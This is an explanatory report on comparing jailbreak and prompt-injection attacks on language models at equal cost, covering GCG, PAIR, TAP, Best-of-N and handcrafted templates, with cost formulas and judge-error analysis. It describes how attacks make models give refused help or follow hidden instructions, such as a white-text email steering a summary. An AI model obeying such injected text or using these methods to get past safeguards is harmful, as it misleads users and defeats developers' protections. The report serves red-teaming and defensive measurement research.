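# Optimized and handcrafted attacks on language models, compared at equal cost

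## What is being compared, and why count the cost?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests and to do what their users want. Both kinds of training can fail. An attack is an input that someone, whether a criminal or one of the developer's own testers, designs to make either kind fail.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a bookseller trains its shopping assistant never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks who the murderer is, but names the murderer when the customer then asks for a school quiz on the book with answers.

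In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in data that the model reads. For example, a pizzeria might send an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI assistant that reads it to recommend the pizzeria. When the recipient asks an email assistant to summarize new messages, the summary includes the recommendation. The US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes this weakness to applications that give the model instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection, but many researchers drop the adjective.

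The difference affects what an attack costs. The bookseller's customer sees every answer and can try again immediately. The pizzeria has to get somebody else's assistant to read its text, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually score an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which it succeeds. An attack that works on 120 of 200 requests has an ASR of 60%. For prompt injection, they count scenarios instead of requests. Each scenario combines a task from the user with a planted instruction that conflicts with it.

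The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Early work on jailbreaks looked for fixed phrases in the response, but the judge is now usually another language model. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 check that the response did more than rephrase the question, gave the information the attacker wanted, and contained some of the requested content. A response counted as a success only if it passed all three checks. On a random sample of 640 responses, GPT-4's verdict matched the majority of three human annotators about 95% of the time.

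Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that many judges count any response short of a refusal as a success, even a useless one, and that judges are themselves open to attack. In *SoK*, a review of 272 papers, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that a success rate belongs to the whole configuration of target model, attack settings, any defense, sample of requests and judge, rather than to the attack.

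Even with all of those fixed, ASR does not measure effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success counts the same whether it took one query or the entire budget.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker's options depend on how much access they have to the model. White-box access means having the weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's output. Anyone can download the weights of open-weight models such as Llama. With them, an attacker can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would shift the output. Black-box access means the attacker can only send text and read the text that comes back, like an ordinary customer of a closed model. Gray-box access adds some limited signals, typically log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible word or word fragment.

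Those probabilities let the attacker see when a change to the prompt has made a compliant opening slightly more likely, even though the model still refused, and build on that change. This progress is hard to see from the text alone, because one refusal looks much like another. NIST lists withholding the probabilities among the possible defenses.

Papers use these labels inconsistently, though. The LAA attack starts from a handwritten template and runs a random search over a suffix. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) classifies it as a gray-box attack, while Chu and colleagues classify it as black-box. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, avoid the word "gray" and distinguish two kinds of black-box access, with and without the model's output scores. Two attacks under the same heading in a results table may therefore have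 had access to quite different information.

### Attacks sorted by what they spend

When comparing costs, it is more useful to sort attacks by what they use up than by mechanism, the usual approach in surveys. A target call is one response from the model under attack. An attacker call is one response from a second model that writes the attack prompts. An attack also has a one-time fixed cost for development and a marginal cost for each request.

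| Kind of attack | Examples | Fixed cost | Marginal cost | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted templates | CodeAttack, CipherChat | A person's time to write them | One target call per template | Text only |
| Repeated sampling | Best-of-N (BoN) | Very little | Many target calls | Text only |
| LLM-driven attacks | PAIR, TAP | Instructions for the attacker model | Target calls, attacker calls, judge calls | Text only |
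| Gradient-based attacks | GCG | Obtaining the weights, tuning the settings | Heavy computation | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning, evolutionary search | Trained attacker models, AutoDAN | Training the attacker, or collecting prompts to start from | From one quick generation to many rounds of search | Varies |
| People adapting by hand | Red-teaming contests | Acquiring the skill | Skilled hours, some target calls | Text only |

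A handcrafted attack, in the strict sense, is a fixed template or transformation that a person wrote and that the attacker applies unchanged to every request. CodeAttack, for instance, presents the request as program code. The attacker eventually runs out of templates to try. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeAttack's eight templates and CipherChat's five with one call each, which used up both sets. Repeated sampling has no such limit. BoN keeps generating random variants of a request until one works, and doesn't use the failures to choose later variants.

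An optimized attack uses the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target responds, a judge scores the response, and the attacker model uses the result to write a better prompt. TAP runs a similar loop but adds an evaluator that discards unpromising prompts before they reach the target, which reduces calls to the target but adds calls to the evaluator.

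GCG adds a short string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of the request and alters it piece by piece, without a second model to write prompts. At each step, the program uses the gradient to pick promising replacement tokens, tries a batch of them, and keeps the version that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Nasr and colleagues give the usual scale as 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix.

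Reinforcement learning uses compute up front to train an attacker model. The model proposes prompts and receives a score for each, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely. Chu and colleagues note that fine-tuning an attacker takes a long time, but that the attacker then produces jailbreaks quickly. Evolutionary search skips the training. It keeps a pool of prompts, makes altered copies and retains the ones that do best.

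The remaining attackers are people who adapt by hand. A red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to test it, reads a refusal, guesses the reason and rewrites the prompt. This process involves learning from failed attempts, but no program. Repeated sampling is automated but doesn't learn from earlier attempts. Both methods are serious competitors, and neither fits neatly under "optimized" or "handcrafted".

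Many real attacks are also hybrids. In Chu and colleagues' sample of 17 methods, the three that use heuristic search (AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and LAA) all start from jailbreaks written by people, because good starting points reduce the space they have to search. GCG, PAIR and TAP don't need these seeds. NIST describes Crescendo, an attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation. People first wrote the turns by hand, and a language model was later used to write them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests only jailbreaks that combine simpler techniques. The attack that He and colleagues built combines one rewrite by a language model, random perturbation and a code-style template.

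When an attack combines handcrafting with optimization, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If a search starts from a template that took an expert a week to write, part of its success is due to the expert, but a count of queries leaves out that week of work.

### An expectation carried over from images

The idea that a program should beat a person at attacking language models comes from image classification. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, and in the early 2010s researchers found that tiny changes to the pixels could make it assign the wrong one. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. The standard problem limits the change to each pixel, often to 8 of 255 brightness steps, so that a picture of a cat still looks like a cat to a person.

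Programs are very good at attacking image classifiers. A pixel's brightness can change by small amounts, and the goal of raising the classifier's error on the correct label can be written as an exact formula. The gradient of that formula shows which way to change every pixel at once. In a short history of the field, Nasr and colleagues recall that simple algorithms of this type, which needed little computation, broke defenses far more effectively than any human could. To mount a strong attack, a person wrote some code and ran it.

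They also point out that this was odd. Elsewhere in computer security, people use tools but devise the best attacks themselves, except when the task is a simple search, such as guessing passwords. Machine learning researchers were used to problems where search worked best, and they kept relying on it when they turned to language models.

Gradient-based attacks worked less well on text than on images. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found the text-optimization attacks of the time too weak to break safety-trained models reliably. The models were still vulnerable, because brute force found working inputs in cases where the optimizers had failed. They also attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, and small changes to the picture were enough to make a model produce almost anything. They guessed that better text attacks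 might one day gain the same control.

Rando and colleagues explain why optimization works poorly for attacks on language models. Gradients guide small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but text is discrete, so a word can only be swapped for another word. "Harmful" also has no formula, so attacks like GCG aim for a stand-in, such as making the model open with an agreeable phrase. With so many possible strings to try, the search becomes, in their words, "extremely inefficient and close to random search", and it usually finds gibberish. Many attacks that do work rely on a persona, a long conversation or ordinary persuasion, which are hard to express as something a program can maximize.

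In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues described the existing automated attacks as slow, expensive, dependent on careful tuning and routinely worse than expert humans. Whether humans do better now depends on which attackers are compared and when. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by self-play. Its developers took scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection challenge, removed the attacks that human red-teamers had written and had GPT-Red write new ones. The new attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human ones had. According to a footnote, this does not mean that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers everywhere. The comparison also used a stock of existing human attacks, not people still working on new ones.

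### Work factor

The limit on pixel changes also made it possible to compare image attacks fairly, by holding them to the same limit. Language models have no equivalent, since any input is allowed. Cost is a natural candidate for a common measure, and computer security has long had a term for it, the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to break a system.

Whether a password is any good depends on who is attacking it and with what. There are 456,976 possible passwords of four letters. Someone who types one every five seconds needs about 26 days to try them all, while a computer that tests a million per second needs less than half a second.

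A language model's work factor is harder to measure, because nobody can list the prompts that an attacker would have to try. Researchers can only attack the model and measure how much effort it takes to succeed. Every figure they get is an upper limit, because a better attack may take less effort.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the idea to language models with a comparison. One model complies with a harmful request at once, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If ten attempts are allowed, the attack success rate is 100% for both models, despite a tenfold difference in effort. They argue that real attackers have limited resources and choose the attack that achieves the most with them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ask a different question, whether a defense can be broken at all, so they give the attacker ample computing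 power.

Ranking attacks by success rate can give a different order from ranking them by cost per success. Suppose two attacks are each run on the same 100 requests. A template costs one cent per request and succeeds on 60, for a total of $1. An automated search costs 50 cents per request and succeeds on 90, for a total of $50. *TRACE* (2026) divides average spending by success rate. By that measure, the template costs 1.7 cents per success and the search costs 56 cents. Using the search instead of the template adds 30 successes for an extra $49, or $1.63 each. A sensible attacker would try the template first and run the search only on the 40 failures. If the search succeeds on 30 of those, the attacker gets 90 successes for $21 instead of $50.

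Measured cases can also look like this, though less dramatically. When Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, PAIR succeeded on 97% of requests within ten steps, and a set of eight fixed templates succeeded on 94%. PAIR needed about 39 TFLOPs (trillions of elementary arithmetic operations) per request to reach a 50% success rate, compared with 23 for the templates.

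The cheaper attack is not better for every attacker. An attacker who wants one particular answer, and finds that the template fails on it, is not helped by its success on 60 others. Reuse can also make the search cheaper than the template. Suppose a single $50 search finds a universal jailbreak, one prompt that works on 90% of requests at one cent per call. The two attacks then cost the same per success at 10,000 requests, and beyond that the search is cheaper.

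The template's price of one cent understates its full cost because it excludes the hours spent writing it. An attacker who copies the template from a published paper avoids that work, but it may have been nearly the whole cost for the person who invented the template.

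## How is the cost of an attack measured?

An attack may require calls to the target model, calls to a second model, tokens, computation, time, money and human effort, and the attacker may also need the target's weights. Researchers usually report only one or two of these, so an attack's cost looks low when most of it is in something they didn't report.

### Calls

He and colleagues give every attack the same budget of B target calls per request and stop at the first success. For each request i, let s_i be 1 if the attack succeeds within B calls and 0 if it doesn't. Let c_i be the number of calls it used, which is B if it never succeeded. For n requests:

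```
ASR@B                = (s_1 + s_2 + ... + s_n) / n
average target calls = (c_1 + c_2 + ... + c_n) / n
```

Suppose an attack may use up to ten calls on each of four requests. It succeeds on the first request at call 1, on the second at call 3 and on the third at call 8, and it fails on the fourth. ASR@10 is 75%, ASR@5 is 50%, and the average is (1 + 3 + 8 + 10) / 4 = 5.5 calls. The fourth request counts as 10 calls only because the researchers set that limit, and the number it would have taken is unknown. If the limit were 100 and the attack still failed, the average would be 28. Averages are therefore comparable only when the call limit is the same.

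He and colleagues count every response the target generates as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and those collected while an attack warms up. Ten responses requested in one batch count as ten calls. For a set of K handcrafted templates, which is used up after K calls, they report ASR@K without averaging. They run the target at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, so retrying a template would normally produce the same response.

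Calls to the target model are a practical measure of an attack's cost because every black-box attack makes them and anyone can count them, even on a closed model. They are also scarce, because providers set rate limits, watch for abuse and suspend accounts.

But calls differ in size. He and colleagues allowed most models 1,024 tokens of output per call, and allowed 3,072 for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Counting only target calls also leaves out the work an attack does away from the target, which is a larger omission. With a budget of 20 target calls per request, TAP averaged about 50 attacker calls. ReNeLLM, another LLM-driven attack, could rewrite a prompt up to ten times before sending it to the target. Counting target calls favors attacks like these, and it favors templates, because the work of writing them was done beforehand. It most disadvantages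 repeated sampling, which involves almost no work besides calling the target.

It isn't clear what to count as a query in a gradient-based attack. When GCG scores a batch of candidate suffixes, the target model doesn't generate a response to each one. Ehghaghi and colleagues count each step as one query, although each of their steps scores 128 candidates. Nasr and colleagues count every candidate, so they report 256,000 queries for a 500-step run that would be 500 queries if counted by step.

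He and colleagues record attacker calls separately, which shows how many TAP and ReNeLLM use to reduce their target calls. Templates, BoN and GCG use none. The count does not reflect the size of the attacker model, so a call to a small model on a single graphics card counts the same as a call to the best model on the market. It also leaves out the cost of training the attacker model.

### Tokens and FLOPs

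Token counts reflect the length of each call, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. Unlike call counts, they include the earlier text that an attacker resends during a long conversation. If each turn adds 300 tokens and the attacker resends the whole conversation every time, five turns use 300 + 600 + 900 + 1,200 + 1,500 = 4,500 tokens, three times the length of the finished conversation.

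Raw token totals can also be misleading. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents that reads a paper about a jailbreak and writes a working program for the attack. On a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens per attack. Of these, 3.24 million were cached, meaning the provider had already processed the text and could reuse the results. Only about a sixth of the tokens were new, and Fang and colleagues warn that the total overstates the practical cost.

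A token also takes more compute to process on a large model than on a small one, so counting tokens favors attacks that send short prompts to large models. Counting FLOPs corrects for model size. Processing L tokens, called a forward pass, takes about 2NL FLOPs on a model with N parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), because each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass.

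Ehghaghi and colleagues use this rule to price one step of three attacks:

```
template = 2 × N_T × L_R  +  2 × N_J × L_J
PAIR     = template  +  2 × N_A × L_A
GCG      = template  +  (128 + 3) × 2 × N_T × L_S
```

N_T, N_J and N_A are the numbers of parameters in the target, the judge and the attacker model. L_R is the length of the target's response, L_J the length of the text that the judge reads, and L_A the length of what the attacker model reads and writes. L_S is the length of the request plus GCG's suffix. The 128 is the number of candidates that GCG scores at each step. The 3 covers the gradient, with 2 for the backward pass and 1 for the extra work of choosing replacement tokens.

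### One step against a 7-billion-parameter model

Take a target with 7 billion parameters that writes a 250-token response, and a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 500 tokens. GCG's request and suffix come to 100 tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues give no average length for PAIR's attacker, so assume that a 7-billion-parameter attacker reads and writes 600 tokens. In TFLOPs, one step costs:

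| Attack | Target's response | Judge | Rewriting or search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 3.5 | 8.0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| PAIR | 3.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 19.9 |
| GCG | 3.5 | 8.0 | 183.4 | 194.9 |

A GCG step takes about 17 times as much compute as trying a template, and nearly all of the difference comes from scoring the 128 candidates. At the usual scale of 500 steps with 512 candidates each, the search alone would take about 360,000 TFLOPs.

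The judge accounts for 70% of the template's compute, so the comparison depends heavily on how much text the judge reads. Ehghaghi and colleagues state an average of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which doesn't fit their own results. In their table, templates reached a 50% success rate on a model with half a billion parameters using 8.2 TFLOPs per request. The judge alone would need 32 TFLOPs to read 2,000 tokens. If it read 500 tokens, one attempt would take 0.25 TFLOPs for the response and 8 for the judge, which is almost exactly the published figure.

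The paper's appendix also suggests a shorter text, because the researchers cut the request to 1,000 characters and the response to 1,500 before passing them to the judge. At four characters per token, that is about 625 tokens, and the judge's instructions bring the total to at most about 900.

The formula also fails to reproduce at least one GCG result. By the formula, a single step on the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 without safety training should take at least 168 TFLOPs, yet the table lists 59.3 as the compute needed to reach 50%. The exact ratios between attacks therefore deserve some caution.

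A GCG step would cost six times as much as a template if the judge read 2,000 tokens, and 53 times as much if the judge cost nothing. An attacker who reads the answers personally doesn't need a judge model for a template, but PAIR needs a verdict at each step. Including a judge in the cost of every attack therefore adds the same amount to each step, which makes low-cost attacks look closer in cost to high-cost ones than they are. On the half-billion-parameter model, the judge accounts for 97% of the cost of a template.

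The formula also favors the template by counting the compute the target uses to generate its response but not to process the prompt. If a template describes an elaborate persona in 500 tokens, processing it adds 7 TFLOPs and raises the total from 11.5 to 18.5. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) counts both input and output tokens.

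FLOP totals also depend on whether the software uses KV caching, which stores and reuses the model's results for the text so far. A model writes one token at a time, and without caching it processes the whole text again for every new token. For a 250-token response to a 100-token prompt, it would process about 56,000 tokens without caching and 350 with it, a 160-fold difference. Boreiko and colleagues report some of their totals without KV caching, so those totals are not directly comparable with figures that assume it.

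### Time and money

Elapsed time matters to an attacker who is waiting for an answer, but it depends on the hardware and on how much of the attack runs in parallel. Measuring it favors BoN, which can send all its variants at once because no attempt depends on another. PAIR has to wait for each response before it writes the next prompt, but it can run several conversations at once. Boreiko and colleagues ran 20 conversations of three steps each, which allows up to 60 target calls in roughly the time of three, if the service permits it. They also tested BEAST, which normally stops after one minute, but they replaced this rule because it made BEAST impossible to compare with the other attacks.

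GPU-hours add up the time used on every graphics card, so an attack doesn't look faster just because it ran on many cards at once. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack on 200 requests, with at most ten steps per request. On one card, a run took about half an hour to an hour with templates or PAIR, and three to ten hours with GCG. GPU-hours still depend on the type of card, because the same number of FLOPs takes a different amount of time on a different card.

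Money can be used to add up resources that have no other common unit. An attacker might pay a company per token to use the target model, rent a graphics card by the hour to run the attacker model, and pay someone a wage. At an assumed rent of $1 per GPU-hour, each request in the runs by Ehghaghi and colleagues would cost up to half a cent with templates or PAIR, and 1.5 to 5 cents with GCG.

The dollar cost of an attack changes as prices change, and it varies between attackers, some of whom use free or stolen accounts. It also leaves out losses that aren't billed, such as the suspension of an account that the attacker can't easily replace. Attacks made from free materials, such as published templates and downloadable weights, look cheap in dollars even when somebody else paid a lot to produce those materials.

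### Human hours and access to weights

Computers log calls and tokens automatically, but the time spent inventing a template goes unrecorded unless someone writes it down. The counts reported by He and colleagues leave this work out, as they acknowledge. Leaving it out favors handcrafted attacks and human red-teamers, while counting only human hours would favor automated attacks, however much computation they used. Hours are also hard to compare between people, because an expert may achieve in one hour what a beginner can't in fifty. Records of the time spent on a successful template also usually omit the time spent on earlier ideas that failed.

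Reusing an attack takes much less work than inventing one. The agents built by Fang and colleagues took 28 minutes on average (range 3 to 96) to turn a paper into a working program, and no person had to write code. For 22 of the 30 attacks, the agents could also consult code released with the original paper. The new programs' success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, some higher and some lower. The conversion time measures the fixed work of adopting a published method, excluding the research behind it.

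Access to the weights is more like an entry requirement than a quantity. An ordinary customer can't buy the weights of a closed model, so a comparison that ignores access favors GCG, which needs them. An attacker can partly get around the requirement by running GCG on an open model, called a surrogate, and sending the finished suffix to the closed one. The computation then depends on the size of the surrogate, and the attack may need only one call to the closed model. The suffix may not work there, though, so a successful attack may take more computation than one search on the surrogate.

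### Turning spending into a score

After choosing a unit, researchers still have to combine an attack's cost with its success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot a risk-compute curve, with one point for each limit on the number of steps. Each point shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average FLOPs used per request. They then summarize the curve with single numbers.

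The simplest measure is compute to 50% risk, the lowest average compute at which the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. Suppose a curve passes through 40% at 10 TFLOPs, 60% at 20 and 70% at 30. The definition uses only measured points, so compute to 50% risk is 20 TFLOPs, although a straight line between the first two points would cross 50% at 15. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so the gaps between points can be wide. If an attack never reaches 50%, they record its compute to 50% risk as infinite, whether it reached 49% or only 2%.

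The area under the curve uses all the points. Starting from zero, the example has an area of 2 + 5 + 6.5 = 13.5. Dividing by the maximum compute of 30 TFLOPs gives 0.45, the average height of the curve. A higher number means the attack succeeded earlier in its run.

Ehghaghi and colleagues call this quantity average efficiency. Their formula gives a unitless number between 0 and 1, but their table lists risk per TFLOP, so the published values can't come from the formula as printed. Averages from the formula would also be hard to compare across attacks, because they would cover very different ranges of compute. By the per-step figures above, ten steps use at most 115 TFLOPs for a template and about 1,950 for GCG.

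Cost per success is easier to interpret. In the example with four requests, the attack used 22 calls and succeeded three times, which is 7.3 calls per success. Dividing the average of 5.5 calls by the success rate of 0.75 gives the same answer. *TRACE* derives the general rule in this way. If an attack spends an average budget b on each of n requests, it spends nb in total and succeeds n × ASR times. The n cancels:

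```
cost per success = b / ASR
cost ratio       = cost per success with the defense / cost per success without it
```

*TRACE* presents a defense against multi-turn jailbreaks and uses the ratio to show how much more work the defense creates for the attacker. A ratio of 5 means each success takes five times as much work as on the undefended model.

The budget unit varies between attacks. Crescendo's budget is counted in conversation turns, ActorAttack's in whole attempts, and ICON's in the number of times the attack reformulates the request. The unit cancels within each ratio, so it is fair to compare two defenses against the same attack. The ratios don't show which attack takes less work, because a turn and a whole attempt are different amounts of work.

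The ratio also becomes unstable when successes are rare. The largest ratio in *TRACE* is 122, for ICON. On 120 requests, the defense reduced ICON's successes from 104 (86.7%) to 2 (1.7%). That drop alone multiplies the cost by 52, and a larger average budget accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.3. The ratio would have been about 81 with three successes, about 244 with one, and infinite with none.

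### Fixed costs and the break-even point

All of these scores leave out the fixed cost, which the attacker pays before the first request. Let F be the fixed cost, c the marginal cost per request, m the number of requests and p the success rate. The attacker spends F + mc in total and succeeds mp times, so:

```
cost per success = (F + mc) / (mp) = F / (mp) + c / p
```

The fixed cost per request shrinks as the attacker makes more requests, while the marginal cost stays the same. Reuse therefore favors attacks with a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost.

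Suppose a template takes $100 of somebody's time to write, costs $0.01 per request and succeeds on 60% of requests. An automated search costs nothing to set up but $0.20 per request, and succeeds on 80%. The search always costs 0.20 / 0.8 = $0.25 per success. At 100 requests, the template costs $101 for 60 successes, or $1.68 each. At 10,000 requests, it costs $200 for 6,000 successes, or about $0.03 each.

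To find where the two are equal, call the template attack 1 and the search attack 2, set their costs per success equal and solve for m:

```
m = (F1/p1 - F2/p2) / (c2/p2 - c1/p1)
  = (100/0.6 - 0) / (0.20/0.8 - 0.01/0.6)
  = 714
```

The template becomes cheaper than the search after about 714 requests. This break-even point depends on who pays the fixed cost. Someone who copies the template for free has no fixed cost (F = 0) and pays 1.7 cents per success from the first request. If 50 people share the original $100, each breaks even after about 14 requests.

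Optimized attacks also have fixed costs, and a paper that reports only their marginal cost leaves these out, just as a paper that treats a template as free leaves out the cost of developing it.

### One total or separate counts?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for measuring an attack by its total FLOPs, because FLOPs don't depend on the graphics card or the software and put gradient steps, attacker calls and target calls on one scale. Anyone who wants energy, GPU-hours or dollars can multiply the total by the appropriate factor.

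He and colleagues object that these resources are not interchangeable. In the example above, one GCG step and 17 tries with templates both use about 195 TFLOPs, but the GCG step produces one response from the target and the templates produce 17. That difference may determine whether the attack is possible on a service that suspends accounts after ten suspicious prompts. They also point out that outsiders generally can't calculate the FLOPs of a closed model, because the company doesn't publish the necessary information.

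The objection also weakens the claim that one factor converts FLOPs into money. A single factor works if the attacker runs both models on the same rented card. But if the attacker pays a company for access to the target and runs the attacker model at home, each model has its own price per FLOP, and attacks could rank differently by total FLOPs than by dollars.

Counting target calls and attacker calls separately avoids this problem but often doesn't rank the attacks. He and colleagues say that one attack dominates another if it uses no more of either kind of call and fewer of at least one. Suppose attack A needs 5 target calls and 30 attacker calls to reach a given success rate, and attack B needs 15 target calls and 5 attacker calls. Neither dominates the other. If a target call costs as much as r attacker calls, A costs 5r + 30 and B costs 15r + 5, so A costs less when r is above 2.5.

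A FLOP total sets r, the weight of a target query relative to an attacker-model query, from the sizes of the models. If the texts are equally long and the target is ten times as large as the attacker model, r is 10. On a closed service with strict abuse detection, r could be much higher because the attacker can lose their account, which isn't a risk with a downloaded model. A single total works well for comparing attacks on an open model that the researchers run themselves. For closed services, it is safer to report the two query counts separately, since readers can then apply their own value of r.

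Researchers also disagree about what a high total means. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive may protect a model as effectively as making them fail more often. Boreiko and colleagues, who are more cautious, compared two filters that reject prompts made of unnatural text on the first 50 requests of a standard test set. One filter looked up how common each pair of neighboring tokens is, and the other used the language model itself to measure how natural the text was.

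Attacks adapted to each filter succeeded on 62% of requests, but the median cost was about 4.5 times as high against the second. Boreiko and colleagues say that this higher cost creates a false sense of security, since researchers with limited computing power may fail to find attacks that exist. But the cost is also an obstacle for an attacker with a small budget. The two positions are compatible if the cost figure describes only the best attack known today, since a better one might require less.

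Neither side has a good way to measure the cost of a ready-made prompt. Boreiko and colleagues use FLOPs to measure the effort of creating a jailbreak, and they concede that a list of finished jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. They add that AutoDAN and PRS (also known as LAA) use ready-made starting points, which hide part of the cost of both attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the target's response and the judge toward a template's cost, but not the work of inventing the template. Counting calls also misses this work, because the prompt's author experimented before the count began.

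Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made prompts have little lasting value, because developers will probably patch newer models against them. A patch limits m in the break-even formula. If a patch stops the $100 template from working after 500 requests, the attacker has paid $105 for 300 successes, or 35 cents each, and the search, at 25 cents, would have been cheaper.

How quickly this happens seems to depend on the model. The eight templates that succeeded on 94% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, came from a 2023 paper. In tests by He and colleagues, CodeAttack's 2024 templates succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% of requests to both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those lower rates may reflect specific patches or better safety training in general. A template that works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model will keep working on it, because the developer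 can't patch that copy.

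## What can make a comparison unfair even at equal budgets?

A comparison can favor one attack even when both get the same number of target calls. One reason is that a judge may mark a failed attempt as a success, and an attack that makes more attempts has more chances to benefit from this error.

### Judge errors add up over attempts

A false positive occurs when the judge marks a failed response as a success. Let f be the chance of this on each failed response, and suppose that the model never gives in, so all B attempts on a request fail. The judge gets one response right with probability 1 − f. If its errors are independent, it gets all B right with probability (1 − f)^B, so the chance that it reports at least one success is:

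```
false success rate after B attempts = 1 - (1 - f)^B
```

The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* had a false-positive rate of 2.3% when its developers checked it against human labels. At that rate, a worthless template that gets one call per request would appear to succeed on 2.3% of requests, while a worthless attack would appear to succeed on 17% with 8 attempts per request and on 90% with 100.

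Many judges have higher false-positive rates. Boreiko and colleagues tested six judges on 2,000 responses they had labeled by hand and found rates from 3% to 10%. At 10%, an attack that never works would appear to succeed on 57% of requests after only 8 attempts at each.

The true inflation is probably smaller, because errors cluster on certain kinds of request. The judge in *AI Security Leaderboard* misjudged 7.6% of failed responses on chemical threats, but under 3% in every other domain. In the extreme case where one request in ten has an error rate of 23% and the rest have none, the average is still 2.3%, but the false success rate is 9% after 8 attempts and can never exceed 10%. For attacks that ignore the judge's verdicts, the formula is best treated as an upper bound.

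Judges also miss real successes, which hurts attacks that get only one try. The same judge missed 23.6% of real successes. Suppose a template with one call and a search with 8 calls both truly work every time on the same 60% of requests. If the judge's errors were independent, the template would score 47% and the search 67%, because each extra call gives the judge another chance to recognize a real success or count a failure as a success. People could remove the false positives by checking the reported successes, which takes at most one reading per request, however many attempts the attack made.

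An attack that uses a scorer to guide its search has a further advantage if the judge applies similar criteria. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, describe a gradient-based attack that samples responses from the target, scores them for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal, and searches for a suffix that produces the best one. The judge in their comparison uses nearly the same criteria. The attack scored 100% on four models, while the strongest earlier attacks averaged 53.2%. Xiu and colleagues graded every attack with this judge to keep the comparison fair, but only their own attack was optimized for similar criteria. Some of the gap may be real, and a judge with different criteria would help show how much.

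Even a judge with no connection to any attack can be more accurate on one than on another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation for a single attempt, where t is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes:

```
expected ASR = t × (true ASR) + f × (1 - true ASR)
```

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the measured ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. On the first model, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it counts 90% and 30%. The same arithmetic applies to two attacks on one model. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes, like those GCG produces, make models ramble in ways that judges mistake for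 compliance. If so, the error favors gradient-based attacks.

Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results for one attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### One answer or the best of many

Success rates also depend on how many responses an attack can choose from. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 comparison of GCG and Generation Exploitation on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation sends the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It scored 89%, and GCG scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses per request and submitted the best one, while GCG ran for 500 steps, then collected and submitted one response using its final suffix.

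A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The published figures therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging GCG on responses to 392 of the suffixes it found during its search.

Giving the "no attack" baseline fewer attempts than the attacks can also make it look weak. Chu and colleagues sent their 160 requests to Llama 2 7B once each, without any jailbreak, and 31% succeeded. Their best attack, LAA, succeeded on 88%, but the attacks had about 50 attempts per request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, 83% succeeded at least once. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

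Judge error could have inflated that 83%. A judge with a false-positive rate of 2.3% could wrongly mark up to 69% of requests as successes after 50 attempts at each, and very random text may be harder to judge. The result is stronger evidence that the old baseline was too weak than that LAA's search adds almost nothing.

In most tests, an attack stops as soon as the judge scores a response as a success. A real attacker doesn't have the benchmark's judge and has to read the responses or build a scorer. Leaving this work out of the budget favors attacks that produce many responses, especially repeated sampling.

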